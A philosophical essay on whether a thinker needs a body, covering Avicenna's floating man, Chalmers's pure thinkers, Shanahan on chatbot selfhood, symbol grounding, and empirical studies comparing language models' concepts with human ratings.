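There could be something that thinks and has no body. It need not exist, and nobody need be able to build it.

Researchers can examine only actual thinkers, and every uncontroversial example has a body. Thought experiments therefore matter more here than in most of science. To find out whether a bodiless thinker is possible, we can start by trying to conceive of one, and then ask how strongly success supports that possibility.

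### A man floating in the air

The best-known attempt to conceive of a mind apart from its body comes from the Persian philosopher Avicenna (Ibn Sina), who died in 1037. He asks readers to suppose that they have been created all at once, fully developed, and are floating in air or empty space. Their eyes are covered, the air does not press on them, and their limbs are spread out so that none touch. Avicenna is sure that someone in this state would affirm their own existence without affirming that they had limbs, a heart or a brain, or any length, width or depth. He concludes that the soul is distinct from the body.

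The usual objection is that we can be aware of something without knowing everything it is. Adamson (2025), in *Avicennan and Cartesian Doubt*, compares the inference to thinking that Peter Parker is not Spider-Man because one can be aware of Peter Parker without being aware of Spider-Man. The floating man might likewise be a body without knowing it.

Adamson and Benevich (2018), in *The Thought Experimental Method*, defend Avicenna by appealing to his theory of knowledge. He held that anyone who grasps a thing's essence can grasp everything that belongs to that essence. We can understand what a triangle is without thinking of its sides as equal, so equal sides are not essential to triangles. If the floating man grasps the essence of his soul without thinking of a body, then a body is not essential to the soul. With this theory, the argument no longer confuses what we know with what there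 is. But the theory is hard to accept now, because people understood what water was for thousands of years without suspecting that it had to contain hydrogen.

In *Conscious Thought Under Sensory Deprivation*, Almotahari finds a simpler argument in the same passage. Each of us knows himself directly, without using the senses, but nobody knows his body in this way, so nobody is identical with his body. Similarly, if Lady Gaga is widely known and Jane Bloggs is not, they must be different people. Almotahari points out that even if the argument succeeds, it does not follow that anyone could survive the death of his body. This seems right, because two things can be distinct even if one cannot exist without the other, as a smile cannot exist without a face.

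Scholars also disagree about what Avicenna wanted to prove. Adamson and Benevich think he was asking what the soul is, while *The Flying and the Masked Man, One More Time* (2020) takes him to be asking whether it exists independently of the body. What the case can show matters more than what he intended when we assess the claim that every mind must have a body.

Chalmers notes that later writers used the floating man to argue about thinking rather than the soul. In the Middle Ages, for instance, Matthew of Aquasparta took the thought experiment to show that self-consciousness does not require sensory knowledge. The man has only just come into existence and has never sensed anything, yet he thinks about himself. If he is possible, a being can think without ever having sensed anything.

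But the man still has senses he could use. His eyes would work if someone uncovered them, and his limbs would feel each other if they touched. He may also be able to feel where his limbs are or how his stomach is, and to form mental images. In *Do Language Models Require Sensory Grounding for Meaning and Understanding?* (2023), a set of slides for a debate, Chalmers puts a question mark after the suggestion that the man has no sensory capacities. It is doubtful that one could strengthen the case by arguing that thinking cannot depend on a capacity the thinker isn't using. Understanding the word "red" may well depend on being able to recognise red things, even for someone sitting in the dark.

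The floating man thought experiment does even less to refute the claim that thinkers need bodies, because the man in it has a body. He doesn't notice his heart or brain working, but that doesn't show he could think without them.

### A thinker with no senses at all

Chalmers's pure thinkers have never had any capacity to sense, and they have no mental imagery either. His example is an AI system with no inputs or outputs. It resembles the one in Robert Sawyer's novel *Wake*, which gradually wakes up and starts to think without having any senses, though Sawyer's system may have something like voices in its head, which we would have to remove. To keep the case simple, Chalmers suggests that the system at first thinks only about arithmetic. It judges that one plus one is two, and goes on to prove that there are infinitely many primes. His argument is this:

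1. A system that thinks about arithmetic without ever having been able to sense is conceivable, at least at first sight.
2. Whatever is conceivable at first sight is possible, unless there is a defeater.
3. There is no defeater.
4. So a pure thinker is possible.

A defeater is a reason to withdraw the conclusion, and there are two kinds. Some show that we had not conceived of anything coherent. For example, we seem able to conceive of a village barber who shaves all and only the villagers who don't shave themselves. But the barber is a villager too, so he would have to shave himself if and only if he didn't. Other defeaters give us reason not to infer possibility even from a coherent conception. We can easily conceive of water without hydrogen, but on the standard view chemistry has shown that it is impossible.

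A creature without senses could still have a living body, so the possibility of a pure thinker does not by itself refute the claim that thinkers need bodies. Chalmers's example of a computer with no inputs or outputs would refute it. Such a computer is a physical thing, but it has no sensors or limbs and isn't alive, so it lacks a body in every sense that 4E authors usually have in mind.

### Looking for a defeater

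The defeater Chalmers takes most seriously is that thinking might have a hidden essence, as water does. He knows of no convincing candidate for such an essence that would tie thinking to the senses. He considers five views that might supply one, and distinguishes a weak version of each, which covers some thinking, from a strong version, which covers all of it. Only the strong versions would rule out pure thinkers, and he argues that the evidence supports only the weak ones.

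Concept empiricism is the view that concepts are partly made of sensory experiences or representations. This is plausible for *red* but much less so for *two*. Even if it is true of all human concepts, as Barsalou and the philosopher Jesse Prinz have argued, other thinkers could have concepts of a different kind.

Externalism is the view that what we think depends partly on our surroundings. Suppose a woman on Earth has an exact double on Putnam's planet, where the lakes contain XYZ. When they think "water is wet", the woman is thinking about H2O and her double about XYZ, although there is no relevant difference inside them. Tyler Burge argued that a thinker's relations to other people can matter too. If a boy uses the word "prime" to mean whatever his teacher means by it, he is thinking about primes partly because of his connection to the teacher. Chalmers accepts that any concept, even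 *two*, can depend on other people in this way, but he sees no reason why it must, since someone who worked out arithmetic alone would not be deferring to anybody.

A critic could still ask what makes any state of an isolated computer a thought about the number two. A pocket calculator's states stand for numbers because people use it to calculate, but nobody uses the isolated computer for anything. Chalmers favours the view that abstract concepts get their content largely from their role in reasoning. This view is more convincing for arithmetic than for most subjects. A set of beliefs that fitted foxes and rabbits might fit some other predator and prey equally well, so their role in reasoning could not make them beliefs about foxes. But arithmetic is arguably about a pattern, so it doesn't matter which things have that pattern.

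The third view, the extended mind thesis, poses no problem, because Clark and Chalmers's argument for it assumes that some thinking happens without outside tools.

Chalmers devotes a single paragraph to the last two views, that bodily processes or motor actions are part of all thinking. Citing recent reviews, he replies that the weak versions are much more plausible. He allows that arithmetic may require mental action but doubts that it requires the ability to move.

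This is a reasonable answer to those two claims, but it doesn't answer the best enactivist argument, which is that a thinker needs norms of its own and only living things have them. Someone doing sums while lying still is alive, so the fact that arithmetic doesn't require movement is irrelevant to this argument. Near the end of his address, Chalmers lists arguments that thought requires biology among those he has not discussed.

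We can try to extend Chalmers's method to them. Suppose the isolated system discovers a mistake in a proof it had accepted, is dissatisfied, and starts again. It seems to be trying to get something right, though we have not said that it does anything to keep itself in existence. An enactivist must either show that this story is incoherent or explain why it is impossible despite being coherent. The argument from life would explain why it is impossible if we had good reason to think that only self-producing things can have norms of their own. That premise is doubtful, so we probably don't have a defeater here either. But this conclusion depends on a dispute about norms that Chalmers does not address.

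### What a pure thinker could think

The historian of philosophy Catherine Wilson thinks Descartes should have warned his readers that little of them would be left after death. Without bodies, they would see and hear nothing, feel neither pleasure nor pain, and remember nothing of their past lives. Chalmers agrees that a pure thinker would not have much fun, but thinks it could have many thoughts.

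Such a mind could think "I think, therefore I am", because the concepts *I*, *think*, *exist* and *therefore* do not seem to come from the senses. Nor do *object*, *part*, *cause*, *law*, *chance* and *truth*. It could use these concepts to think about the world outside itself, for example by wondering whether there is another thinker or supposing that something causes its thoughts. It could even entertain a scientific theory, as long as the theory covered only the laws relating certain quantities and not what those quantities are like.

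Chalmers does not count introspection as a sense. If a pure thinker could introspect, it could notice patterns in its own thoughts and look for the best explanation of them, and so develop a small empirical science. Without introspection, it could still speculate about the world, but it would have little evidence.

The pure thinker could not fully grasp *red*, *loud* or *painful*. It would be like the philosopher Frank Jackson's character Mary, who knows all the physical facts about colour but has spent her life in a black and white room. It could know at most how colours are related to one another. Nor could it fully grasp *walking* or *dancing*, or know how to ride a bicycle, though it might have a theory of how bicycles stay up. Chalmers thinks it could understand space as a mathematical structure but not as we experience it. It might understand time better than space if it could notice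 its thoughts following one another.

A pure thinker would also have difficulty thinking about particular things. We can look at a cup and think "that is chipped", but a pure thinker perceives nothing it could call "that", except perhaps its own thoughts. It could not think of Barack Obama as we do, because nothing connects it with him. It could only think of *the person with such-and-such characteristics*, using characteristics it could understand.

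### Adding language

Chalmers next imagines a "pure thinker/talker", a pure thinker that can understand and produce language. It receives words in some digital form, or perhaps by a sort of telepathy, rather than hearing or reading them as we do.

Language connects a pure thinker/talker with particular things. Most of us have never met Obama, but we can think about him because we have heard or read reports from people who were connected with him. A pure thinker/talker could acquire the concept of Obama in the same way. It could also learn about water, and if it had an exact double on Putnam's planet, its word "water" would refer to H2O and its double's to XYZ. If somebody told it that a person was hungry, it could think "that person is hungry", borrowing the speaker's "that". It could learn history, scientific laws and new mathematical results from testimony. It could also talk knowledgeably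 about *red* and *walking*, but it would not fully grasp these concepts.

Whether such a being counts as a pure thinker depends on what counts as a sense. Chalmers defines a sense broadly enough to include any input from the outside world, so a talker that receives text is not a pure thinker. Under that definition, the possibility of a talker cannot refute the thesis that thinking requires sensing. It would refute the claim that thinkers need limbs or living bodies, because receiving text requires neither.

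A defender of embodiment may reply that the talker depends on other people's bodies, since its word "red" refers to red only because some people can see. This is a good point about what the talker's words mean, but it supports a different claim, that a thinker needs to be in touch with someone who has a body. The reply also does not apply to the pure thinker, which proves its theorems without anyone's help.

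### Imagining a thinker or imagining a description

We can easily describe a computer that thinks about prime numbers, but we may only be picturing a machine in a sealed room and labelling it as thinking. In the same way, someone who tries to imagine that a theorem is false may only imagine a newspaper reporting that it is.

Philosophers have raised a more general version of this worry. Stephen Yablo proposed that we are justified in judging something possible if we can imagine a world that we take to make it true. Peter van Inwagen objected that when a case is far from ordinary life, we cannot describe it in the relevant detail. *Modal Epistemology Made Concrete* defends a version of Yablo's criterion and points out that van Inwagen's argument would also count against everyday judgments. We know that the kitchen table could have been a foot to the left, even though we cannot say where every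 molecule would have been.

We need only the details that matter, then, but it is hard to say what those are for a pure thinker. We can specify how a computer stores numbers and derives one formula from another, but not what makes this judging rather than mere calculation. The objection therefore has some force, though we have the same difficulty with a human mathematician's brain.

One reply is to imagine the thinking from the inside. The philosopher Uriah Kriegel describes a mathematical genius called Zoe, who has no sensory experience, pleasure, pain or emotions but still experiences her own reasoning. (She is not quite a pure thinker, because she has had sensory experiences in the past and her brain still processes sensory information.) If seeing that a proof works is an experience in its own right, apart from any pictures or inner speech, we can imagine that experience alone.

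But leaving the body out of what we imagine is different from imagining that it is absent. When we imagine the floating man's thoughts, we leave out his heartbeat, but his heart is still beating. To imagine a thinker without a body, we have to imagine the machine from outside, imagine the thoughts from inside, and suppose that the thoughts belong to the machine. That supposition seems coherent, which is some evidence that it describes a real possibility, but the evidence would be stronger if we could see how the thoughts and the machine were connected.

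### Can we trust what we can conceive?

We may conceive of something carefully and still be wrong to think it possible. Gottlob Frege built his account of arithmetic on principles about sets that seemed obviously coherent to him, until Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from them. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes. For centuries mathematicians found no contradiction in either the conjecture or its denial, although one of the two must be impossible.

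Chalmers's second premise allows for such mistakes because it makes conceivability evidence of possibility rather than proof. We likewise trust eyesight despite optical illusions. Goldbach's conjecture also shows that failing to find a contradiction is weaker evidence than positively imagining a case. Nobody can picture an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes; we can only picture someone announcing that he has found one.

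An opponent can try to turn Chalmers's principle against him. It seems conceivable that thinking has a hidden bodily essence. By the second premise, it is therefore possible that every thinker must have a body. On the usual logic of metaphysical necessity, whatever is possibly necessary is necessary, so every thinker must have a body.

The same principle cannot support both conclusions, so something has gone wrong. Chalmers's side can answer that imagining a particular machine having particular thoughts is better evidence of possibility than merely noticing no contradiction in a claim about all possible worlds, as we do with Goldbach's conjecture. This answer is probably right, but it depends on whether we are really imagining the machine's thoughts. Anyone who thinks we have merely labelled a machine "thinking" will see little difference between the two cases.

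### Other laws of nature

Perhaps a bodiless thinker is possible under laws of nature different from ours. An engineer could reasonably ask what use that possibility is, since no one could build such a thinker if our own laws require minds to have bodies.

The case Chalmers describes does not seem to need strange laws of nature. People can build a computer that proves theorems and disconnect it from everything but its power supply. It is uncertain whether our laws would allow that computer to think. If functionalism is true, thinking consists in having the right organisation, so anything organised like a possible pure thinker thinks in every world, including ours. The only remaining question would be whether our physics allows that organisation. But many people who say that minds need bodies reject functionalism, and they can hold that the same machine thinks in one world and not in another.

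The objection is therefore right that, even if Chalmers's argument succeeds, it does not rule out a law of nature that connects having thoughts with having a body.

### Shanahan and the language of disembodied minds

Chalmers asks whether a disembodied mind is possible. Shanahan tries to describe one in more detail, to see whether we can find a coherent way of talking about consciousness that would suit a chatbot, if we ever came to think of one as conscious. He considers only systems like those of early 2024, without images, tools or memory between conversations, because he finds the extreme case the most revealing.

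He begins with time. William James wrote that the present, as humans experience it, has some width, from which we look back at what has just happened and forward to what is about to happen. A chatbot, however, produces its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, by separate computations. We could stop it between two tokens, wait a year and restart it, and the reply would be the same. If a cook stopped halfway through boiling a pan, by contrast, the pan would boil over.

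Shanahan suggests comparing a chatbot's experience to a string of beads rather than a series of disconnected sparks, because each computation uses the conversation so far to predict what comes next. A person's beads would be like pearls, each much the same as the last, because the world around us usually changes little from one moment to the next. A chatbot's would be in assorted colours, because a token need not resemble the one before it. He thinks we notice change only against a stable background, so a chatbot's experience would lack change as we know it. But he also thinks there may be no fact about how such a being experiences time, and that we may decide not to apply the idea to it at all.

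The self is harder still. When a chatbot uses the word "I", it might refer to the trained model, the running program, all the copies running at once, or a single conversation. In "I will improve because of our conversation", the word must refer to something that outlasts the conversation. In "I was speaking figuratively a moment ago", it may refer only to the participant in this one. Samantha, the AI in the film *Her*, admits to holding thousands of other conversations and being in love with hundreds of other people, but she knows about them all, whereas the copies of a chatbot have no information about one another. We can also edit a conversation, merge it with another, or go back and continue it differently, which we cannot do to a person.

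Shanahan concludes that nothing here is a lasting self, and compares this to the Buddhist idea of emptiness, that nothing exists independently. Influenced by Wittgenstein, he thinks it is misguided to ask what it is like to be a chatbot, and he offers his images as "poetic truth" rather than as a discovery. He thinks there is no ultimately right answer about whether such a being is conscious, only ways of speaking that people may come to agree on.

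His descriptions therefore don't support the third step of Chalmers's argument, and he didn't mean them to. Whether we can find an attractive way of talking about something doesn't settle whether it could exist. The descriptions are relevant, though, to whether we can imagine a bodiless thinker in detail, because a thought seems to need a thinker, and it is unclear who the thinker would be in a chatbot.

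But the difficulties come mostly from pausing and copying, not from the lack of a body. If Chalmers's arithmetical system ran once, on one machine, without interruption, we would have little doubt about which thing was supposed to be thinking. If engineers could pause a robot's control program, copy it and run it in a thousand robots, we would have many of the same doubts about what a robot meant by "I", even though it had arms and legs.

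## What do the arguments and the evidence say about existing AI systems?

Chalmers's isolated theorem-prover is imaginary, but many real systems now work without limbs, sense organs or living tissue. Researchers can test whether such systems can do things that take intelligence in people, such as proving theorems and writing software. But people who agree about everything a system does may still disagree about whether it has a mind.

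### Predictions that machines without bodies would fail

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who drew on Heidegger and Merleau-Ponty, published *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972. He expected computers to master tasks with simple, explicit rules, such as noughts and crosses, and to make only partial progress with chess or difficult proofs. He thought understanding ordinary language in context was beyond them. In his view, people understand a sentence against a background of practical know-how, much of which comes from having a body. To recognise a chair as a chair, for example, we have to know about sitting, and so about tiredness and knees that bend. Dreyfus doubted that anyone could write all this know-how out as facts and rules.

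Rodney Brooks, whose laboratory produced the can-collecting robot Herbert, reached a similar conclusion from engineering. In papers published in 1990 and 1991, he pointed out that evolution took far longer to produce animals that could move and perceive than to develop human language and expertise from them. He inferred that language and reasoning would be fairly simple once a machine could sense and act. He therefore thought researchers were wrong to begin with reasoning and give their programs tidy descriptions of the world. He argued that an intelligent system needs representations grounded in the physical world.

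Both men were writing mainly about programs whose rules people had written by hand. When Dreyfus reissued his book in 1992, he also discussed neural networks, which learn from examples. He accepted that a network could learn the associations its trainer chose. But he thought it could generalise from its own experience as people do only if it had needs, emotions and a body like ours. This is a version of the humanlike-mind claim, and it is harder to refute than his earlier predictions.

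### What the systems have done

Computers had beaten the best human chess players by the end of the 1990s. Ma and Narayanan list later successes by systems with no bodies, including playing Go better than any person, predicting the structures of proteins and discovering new mathematical algorithms. In July 2025 a Google DeepMind system working in ordinary language solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score. By late 2026 such systems were also proving results that were new to mathematicians and completing programming tasks that would take a skilled person many hours. Companies report many of these achievements about their own products and may exaggerate some. But mathematicians can check a proof without trusting whoever announced it, and programmers can run the code.

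We can therefore reject the claims that only a system with a body could prove a difficult theorem, write working software or hold a sensible conversation. Brooks also seems to have been wrong about the order in which abilities had to develop, since language models became fluent without first learning to move around a room.

Dreyfus's reasons have held up better than his predictions. Nobody has written out the background to ordinary language as a list of rules, but language models have learned much of it from enormous amounts of text. Chalmers suggests that this training may give them a good deal of the background that Dreyfus thought a disembodied machine would lack.

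Success at proofs and programs is little evidence of physical skill. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that computers can do chess and mathematics fairly easily but have trouble grasping an object, which almost any child can do. Ma and Narayanan think this is still true of artificial intelligence. They argue that a system can learn some physics from video alone, but concede that a body may be the only practical way to acquire good physical intuition. A defender of embodiment can fairly claim this as a partial success for Brooks. But it does not show that thinking needs a body, because a person who cannot grasp a cup can still think well.

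The defender can also reply, correctly, that proving theorems is not the same as thinking. A pocket calculator outdoes us at arithmetic without having a mind. But anyone who would have counted the failure of disembodied systems as evidence that thinking needs a body should count their success as at least some evidence that it doesn't.

### Learning from people who have bodies

Perhaps language models succeed only because they learned from text written by people with bodies. That text includes millions of reports of experiences such as burning one's tongue on hot coffee. If so, the models' success depends on other people's bodily experience.

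This is a good explanation of how the models learned so much. It also means that their success does not show that language and science could have arisen in a world where nothing had ever had a body. But the unrestricted claim is that every thinker must have a body of its own. People can learn about the deep sea from divers without diving themselves. Likewise, if a system can do well using what people have learned through their bodies, it does not need its own body to do well.

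Some AI systems did not need people's reports. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which Ma and Narayanan cite, learned Go in 2017 by playing against itself, given the rules but no human games. But Go is a small domain with exact rules, so this does not show that a system could learn about coffee in the same way.

Bodies may also make learning more efficient. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, estimate that GPT-3, a model from 2020, was trained on the equivalent of 20,000 years of human reading. A child learns to talk from far less language. If moving and perceiving explain the difference, engineers may have good reason to build robots, but a system without a body could still learn, only less efficiently.

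Chalmers discusses whether senses improve a model's performance on tasks that involve only text. OpenAI tested a text-only version of GPT-4 and one that also took images, and the two did about equally well on law school exams and similar tests. Chalmers suspects that any small advantage for the version with images came from information that happened to be in the images and not in the text. In principle, we could describe every image in words and give the descriptions to the text-only model. It would still have what he calls an indirect sort of sensory grounding, because people with senses wrote the descriptions.

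### How closely do the models' concepts match ours?

If text is enough to reproduce human concepts, a model trained only on text should arrange colours much as we do. In *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, Pavlick (2023) recommends looking for measurable differences between the concepts of models with and without grounding. She argues that if there are none, there is little reason to think that grounding matters for explaining human behaviour.

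In an early experiment of this kind, *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, Patel and Pavlick (2022) tested whether five models trained only on text, four sizes of GPT-2 and the much larger GPT-3, could label directions and colours. They represented a direction as a grid of 0s with a single 1, and a colour as three numbers for its red, green and blue components. After seeing labelled examples, a model had to label new ones. In the harder version, the examples left out some of the words. A model might see examples of *north* and *east* and then have to label *south* and *west*, or see mainly reds and then have to name a navy blue.

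In the harder version, GPT-3's first answer was right 28% of the time for words such as *left* and *up*, 30% for compass directions and 23% for colours. Choosing at random among the relevant words would have been right about 16% of the time for the first group, 13% for compass directions and almost never for colours, of which there were 367. For directions, the smaller models did no better than random choice.

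GPT-3 might have memorised which numbers go with *red*, because tables of colour codes are common on the web. To rule this out, Patel and Pavlick rotated the whole arrangement, so that if *north* pointed east, *south* pointed west. GPT-3 did almost as well as before, scoring 27%, 29% and 21%. When they instead shuffled the words at random, its accuracy fell to 13%, 8% and 11%. It had therefore learned from text how the words in each group relate to one another, and could fit that pattern to new examples.

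The scores were still low, even with generous marking that accepted "red" for "deep tuscan red". The grids and colour codes were also strings of characters, so the experiment shows that a text-only model could match one pattern with another, but not that it knew what red looks like.

Xu and colleagues covered many more kinds of concept. They took about 4,442 words that people had rated on various scales in two earlier surveys, one with 829 participants and the other with 3,500. Some scales, such as how exciting a word is, had no direct connection with the senses. Others measured how strongly people experience a thing through a particular sense, such as smell, or through actions of a particular body part, such as the legs. The researchers gave four models instructions similar to those the participants had received. GPT-3.5 and PaLM had learned from text alone, while GPT-4 and Gemini had also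 learned from images.

For each model and each scale, Xu and colleagues compared how well the model agreed with individual people and how well people agreed with one another.

| Kind of scale | Comparisons in which the model showed no sign of doing worse than another person |
|---|---|
| Not directly about sensing or moving | 16 of 28 |
| Sensory | 4 of 24 |
| Motor | 2 of 20 |

GPT-4 accounted for all six of the successes on sensory and motor scales. An earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), reported correlations with human ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation rose from 0.27 for GPT-3.5 to 0.76 for GPT-4 on the visual scale, and from 0.38 to 0.58 on the scale for the feet and legs. GPT-4 improved most on the scales whose ratings were most closely related to vision, which suggests that its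 training on images helped. But OpenAI had published little about how else the two models differed, so the researchers could not isolate the effect of the images.

These results give some support to the claim that a mind needs a human body to have fully human concepts, but they don't show that the models have no concepts. The scales are about human experience, and at least some of the instructions were to estimate how people would rate the words. A low score therefore means that a model is poor at predicting what people report. A Martian with eight legs and no sense of smell might score just as low, and we wouldn't conclude that it couldn't think.

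Giving a model better information can also reduce the difference without giving it a body. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, trained GPT-4o-mini further on people's sensory and motor ratings of English words. The correlation between the model and people on which words have similar bodily associations rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings, which covered only the senses, also raised the model's agreement with people about movement from about 0.11 to 0.35.

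The model may have learned mainly how to give ratings, because training it on questions and answers about similar material hardly improved its ratings. The information again came from people with bodies, but the finding counts against the idea that a model would need its own body to acquire it. The finding also complicates the explanation in terms of images, because GPT-4o-mini can process images, yet before the extra training its visual ratings had almost no correlation with people's (−0.08).

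Newer models still differ from people when asked open-ended questions about abstract words. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) compared people with 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. Each model listed four properties or situations for each of 293 abstract nouns. The researchers sorted the answers into four categories: sensing and moving, feelings and inner states, social matters, and associations between words. They compared each word's mixture of categories with the mixture in people's answers. The best model's average correlation with people was 0.37, while the researchers estimated that two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. In a second experiment with different words and categories, the figures were 0.33 for the best models and 0.91 for people.

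The models listed more word associations and fewer feelings than people did. Larger models were not reliably closer to people, and the models resembled one another much more than they resembled us. But when Chlapanis and colleagues asked the same models to rate 751 nouns directly on scales such as emotion, colour and movement, larger models did better. The best correlation with people's ratings was 0.76, compared with an estimated 0.89 between people. The models therefore seem to know that *art* is connected with awe, but are less likely than we are to mention it unprompted. This difference in how they and we deal with concepts is real, and may come partly from our having bodies and feelings. But it does not seem to show that the models have no concepts at all, since two thinkers can understand a word while associating different things with it.

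### The symbol grounding argument

A critic may object that none of these comparisons shows that a model's words mean anything to it. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked readers to imagine learning Chinese, as a first language, from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in other Chinese words. Each definition would lead them only to more words they didn't understand. Harnad argued that a computer is in the same position unless it can connect some of its symbols with things in the world. In his example, a system that can recognize horses and stripes through its senses can learn what a zebra is from the description "striped horse."

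*Language writ large* applies this argument to chatbots. It holds that they completely lack the sensorimotor grounding that lets people connect words with things. It suggests that some of the chatbots' apparent understanding comes from regularities in language itself, which appear only in very large amounts of text.

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave a well-known version of the argument in 2020. They imagined two people on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable and learns which replies usually follow which messages, though it has never seen the islands. It then cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders itself. It manages small talk, but when she says that a bear is chasing her and asks how to defend herself with some sticks, it cannot help because it has no idea what bears or sticks are. Bender and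 Koller concluded that a system trained only on the form of language would fail a sufficiently sensitive test.

Part of their argument was a prediction about performance, which has held up poorly. A current chatbot can give sensible advice about bears and sticks because its training text contains a lot about both. A defender of the argument can say that the chatbot still doesn't know what it is talking about, but can no longer cite a failed test as evidence.

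The octopus also has a body, with eight arms, eyes and a metabolism, but it has no contact with the things the islanders talk about. The example therefore suggests that a body is not enough for grounding, and it gives no reason to think that one is necessary.

Grounding is a weaker requirement than a body. A gauge fixed to a riverbank can connect a flood-warning system's symbol for the water level to the actual water, although the system has no limbs and never moves. This connection may be too simple to count as meaning, but giving the system the ability to move would not obviously improve it. A system might also get grounding from other people's words, as Chalmers's imagined thinker/talkers do when they learn about Obama. Anyone who argues that grounding requires a body has to show that only a body can provide the right connection. The sensorimotor argument tries to show this for directions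 such as left and right, but it is much less persuasive for water levels or prime numbers.

People in this debate do not always separate the need for sensory input from the need for a body. When the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness held a debate called *Do Language Models Need Sensory Grounding for Meaning and Understanding?*, Yann LeCun, Brenden Lake and Jacob Browning argued that they do, while Chalmers, Ellie Pavlick and Gary Lupyan argued that they don't. Even if the first side had clearly won, it would not have shown that language models need bodies, since a fixed camera might provide enough sensory grounding.

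### How far Ma and Narayanan's definitions matter

Ma and Narayanan argue that intelligence requires grounding but not embodiment. They draw four properties of intelligence (motivation, prediction, understanding causes and learning from experience) from five well-known definitions, including Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They argue that anything with all four properties would be intelligent by any of the five definitions.

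Their conclusion is that intelligence requires grounding but not a body, and the two parts depend on the definitions in different ways. To show that intelligence does not require a body, they need only show that the four properties together make something intelligent and that something without a body could have them all, even if there are other ways of being intelligent. To show that intelligence requires grounding, they must also show that nothing could be intelligent without at least one of the properties that depend on grounding. They support this by saying that prediction alone would not satisfy any of the five definitions. Someone who thinks that very good prediction is already a kind of intelligence could agree that intelligence does not require a body but deny that it requires grounding.

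They also argue that none of the four properties explicitly requires a body, and conclude rather quickly that a bodiless system could have them. The phrase "being a good swimmer" doesn't explicitly mention water, but nobody becomes a good swimmer without it. Their examples are more convincing. Programs have learned by trial and error in games, and language models improve when they can use tools and see the results. These examples show that a program can have some of the properties to some extent, but the agent that has all four and earns money on the internet is still a thought experiment.

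They define embodiment as "spatial presence in the physical world". They answer the objection that computers are present there by saying that the same computation could run on different hardware. That is a good reason to distinguish a program from the machine it runs on. However, they also define an agent as something that senses its environment, acts on it and then senses the results. Some philosophers would say that anything with such a loop already has a body of a sort.

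Because their definition leaves out consciousness and emotion, their argument concerns only what a bodiless system could do. A critic who thinks that a mind must be conscious, or that things must matter to it, can accept the whole argument and still deny that such a system has a mind.

### What would count as a body?

Clark proposes that we identify a body by what it does. The human body is where willed action first affects the world and where sensing and acting meet. It lets us use our surroundings to save mental work, as when we write down a sum. It is also a stable platform that the brain can rely on, so the brain need not, for example, keep working out how far apart the eyes are. Clark is inclined to say that, for the purposes of cognitive science, a body simply is "whatever plays these roles" in a unified system that processes information.

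On this view, a body need not be made of flesh or be in one place. Clark allows for scattered bodies, bodies in virtual reality, and several bodies belonging to one intelligence. The human body keeps us alive and is also where we sense and act. He thinks these two roles could be separated, and that only the second matters to cognition. If a computer in one city controls a robot in another, the body that matters to its cognition is the robot, even though its power supply is in the computer's city.

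Clark's proposal makes it easier for a software agent to count as having a body. Such an agent, typically a language model with access to tools, can open a file, change it, run a program and read the result. Its actions determine what it receives next, and it can keep notes to reduce the load on its working memory. It is less clear whether the agent has a stable platform, since its tools may change between tasks.

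The word "willed" causes another problem. If having a body requires willed action, we have to decide whether a software agent has a will before we can decide whether it has a body, so we can't use its lack of a body to show that it has no mind. If we drop the requirement of will, a thermostat has at least a rudimentary body.

Shanahan's definition is stricter because it requires a body confined to one part of a lasting, spatially extended world. A software agent working in a folder would not meet it, since a folder is not a region of space. But Shanahan mentions robotic and virtual embodiment as forms that might support consciousness or a self, so he does not restrict embodiment to animals either.

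### Five systems and three requirements

The arguments about perception and life require different sorts of body. The sensorimotor argument requires a practical grasp of how sensation changes with movement. The transcendental arguments require a point of view among objects, and some versions also require awareness of oneself as a solid thing. The life-based argument requires a body that produces and maintains itself.

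| System | Sensorimotor skill | A point of view among objects | Self-production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only language model | No | No | No |
| Software agent with tools | Disputed | Disputed, but probably not | No |
| Agent with a simulated body | Yes, if simulated movement counts | Disputed | No |
| Robot | Yes, if it has learned how its movements affect its sensors | Possibly | No, for ordinary robots |
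| Hypothetical self-producing machine | Only if it also senses and moves | Not from self-production alone | Yes |

A "yes" means that the system meets that requirement, not that it has a mind. A "no" in either of the first two columns is a reason to deny that the system perceives a spatial world. It is also a reason to deny that the system thinks, but only if all thinkers must perceive such a world.

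A text-only model does not meet the sensorimotor skill condition, because it has no movements whose effects it could learn. This holds even if, as Chalmers is tentatively inclined to say, a language model reading a text version of an image file is doing something close enough to seeing that it might count as a sort of sensing. The model's own words do become part of its next input, but that is not enough for perception. If it were, two people playing chess by post would be perceiving each other's boards.

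The software agent is harder to classify because its actions do change what it receives. When it scrolls down a page, new lines appear at the bottom and old ones disappear at the top, and the agent can exploit this regularity. This doesn't count as sensorimotor skill if such skill has to involve moving a body. But on the broader version that Clark suggests, any practical knowledge of how one's actions change one's input might be enough, in which case the agent may have the skill.

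A file system also has something in common with Strawson's world of sounds. The agent can leave a file, return to it, and find that somebody else has changed it. The agent could therefore have some use for the idea of things that exist while it is not reading them. But nothing in a file system is near the agent, to its left or in its way, so the agent lacks the spatial point of view that Merleau-Ponty and Cassam have in mind.

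An agent with a simulated body comes much closer. It might control a figure in a virtual house, see different sides of a table as the figure walks round it, and find that walls stop the figure. Clark would probably call the figure a body. Someone who thinks a perceiver must be among real objects can reply that there is no table, only a computer's record of one. This disagreement is partly about what the agent perceives. The agent may have the skills needed to perceive a table without having a table to perceive, like a person wearing very good virtual-reality goggles.

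The simulated body still fails the life-based requirement, even if the program also simulates hunger and injury. Like a simulated cell, it does not sustain itself with real energy and matter.

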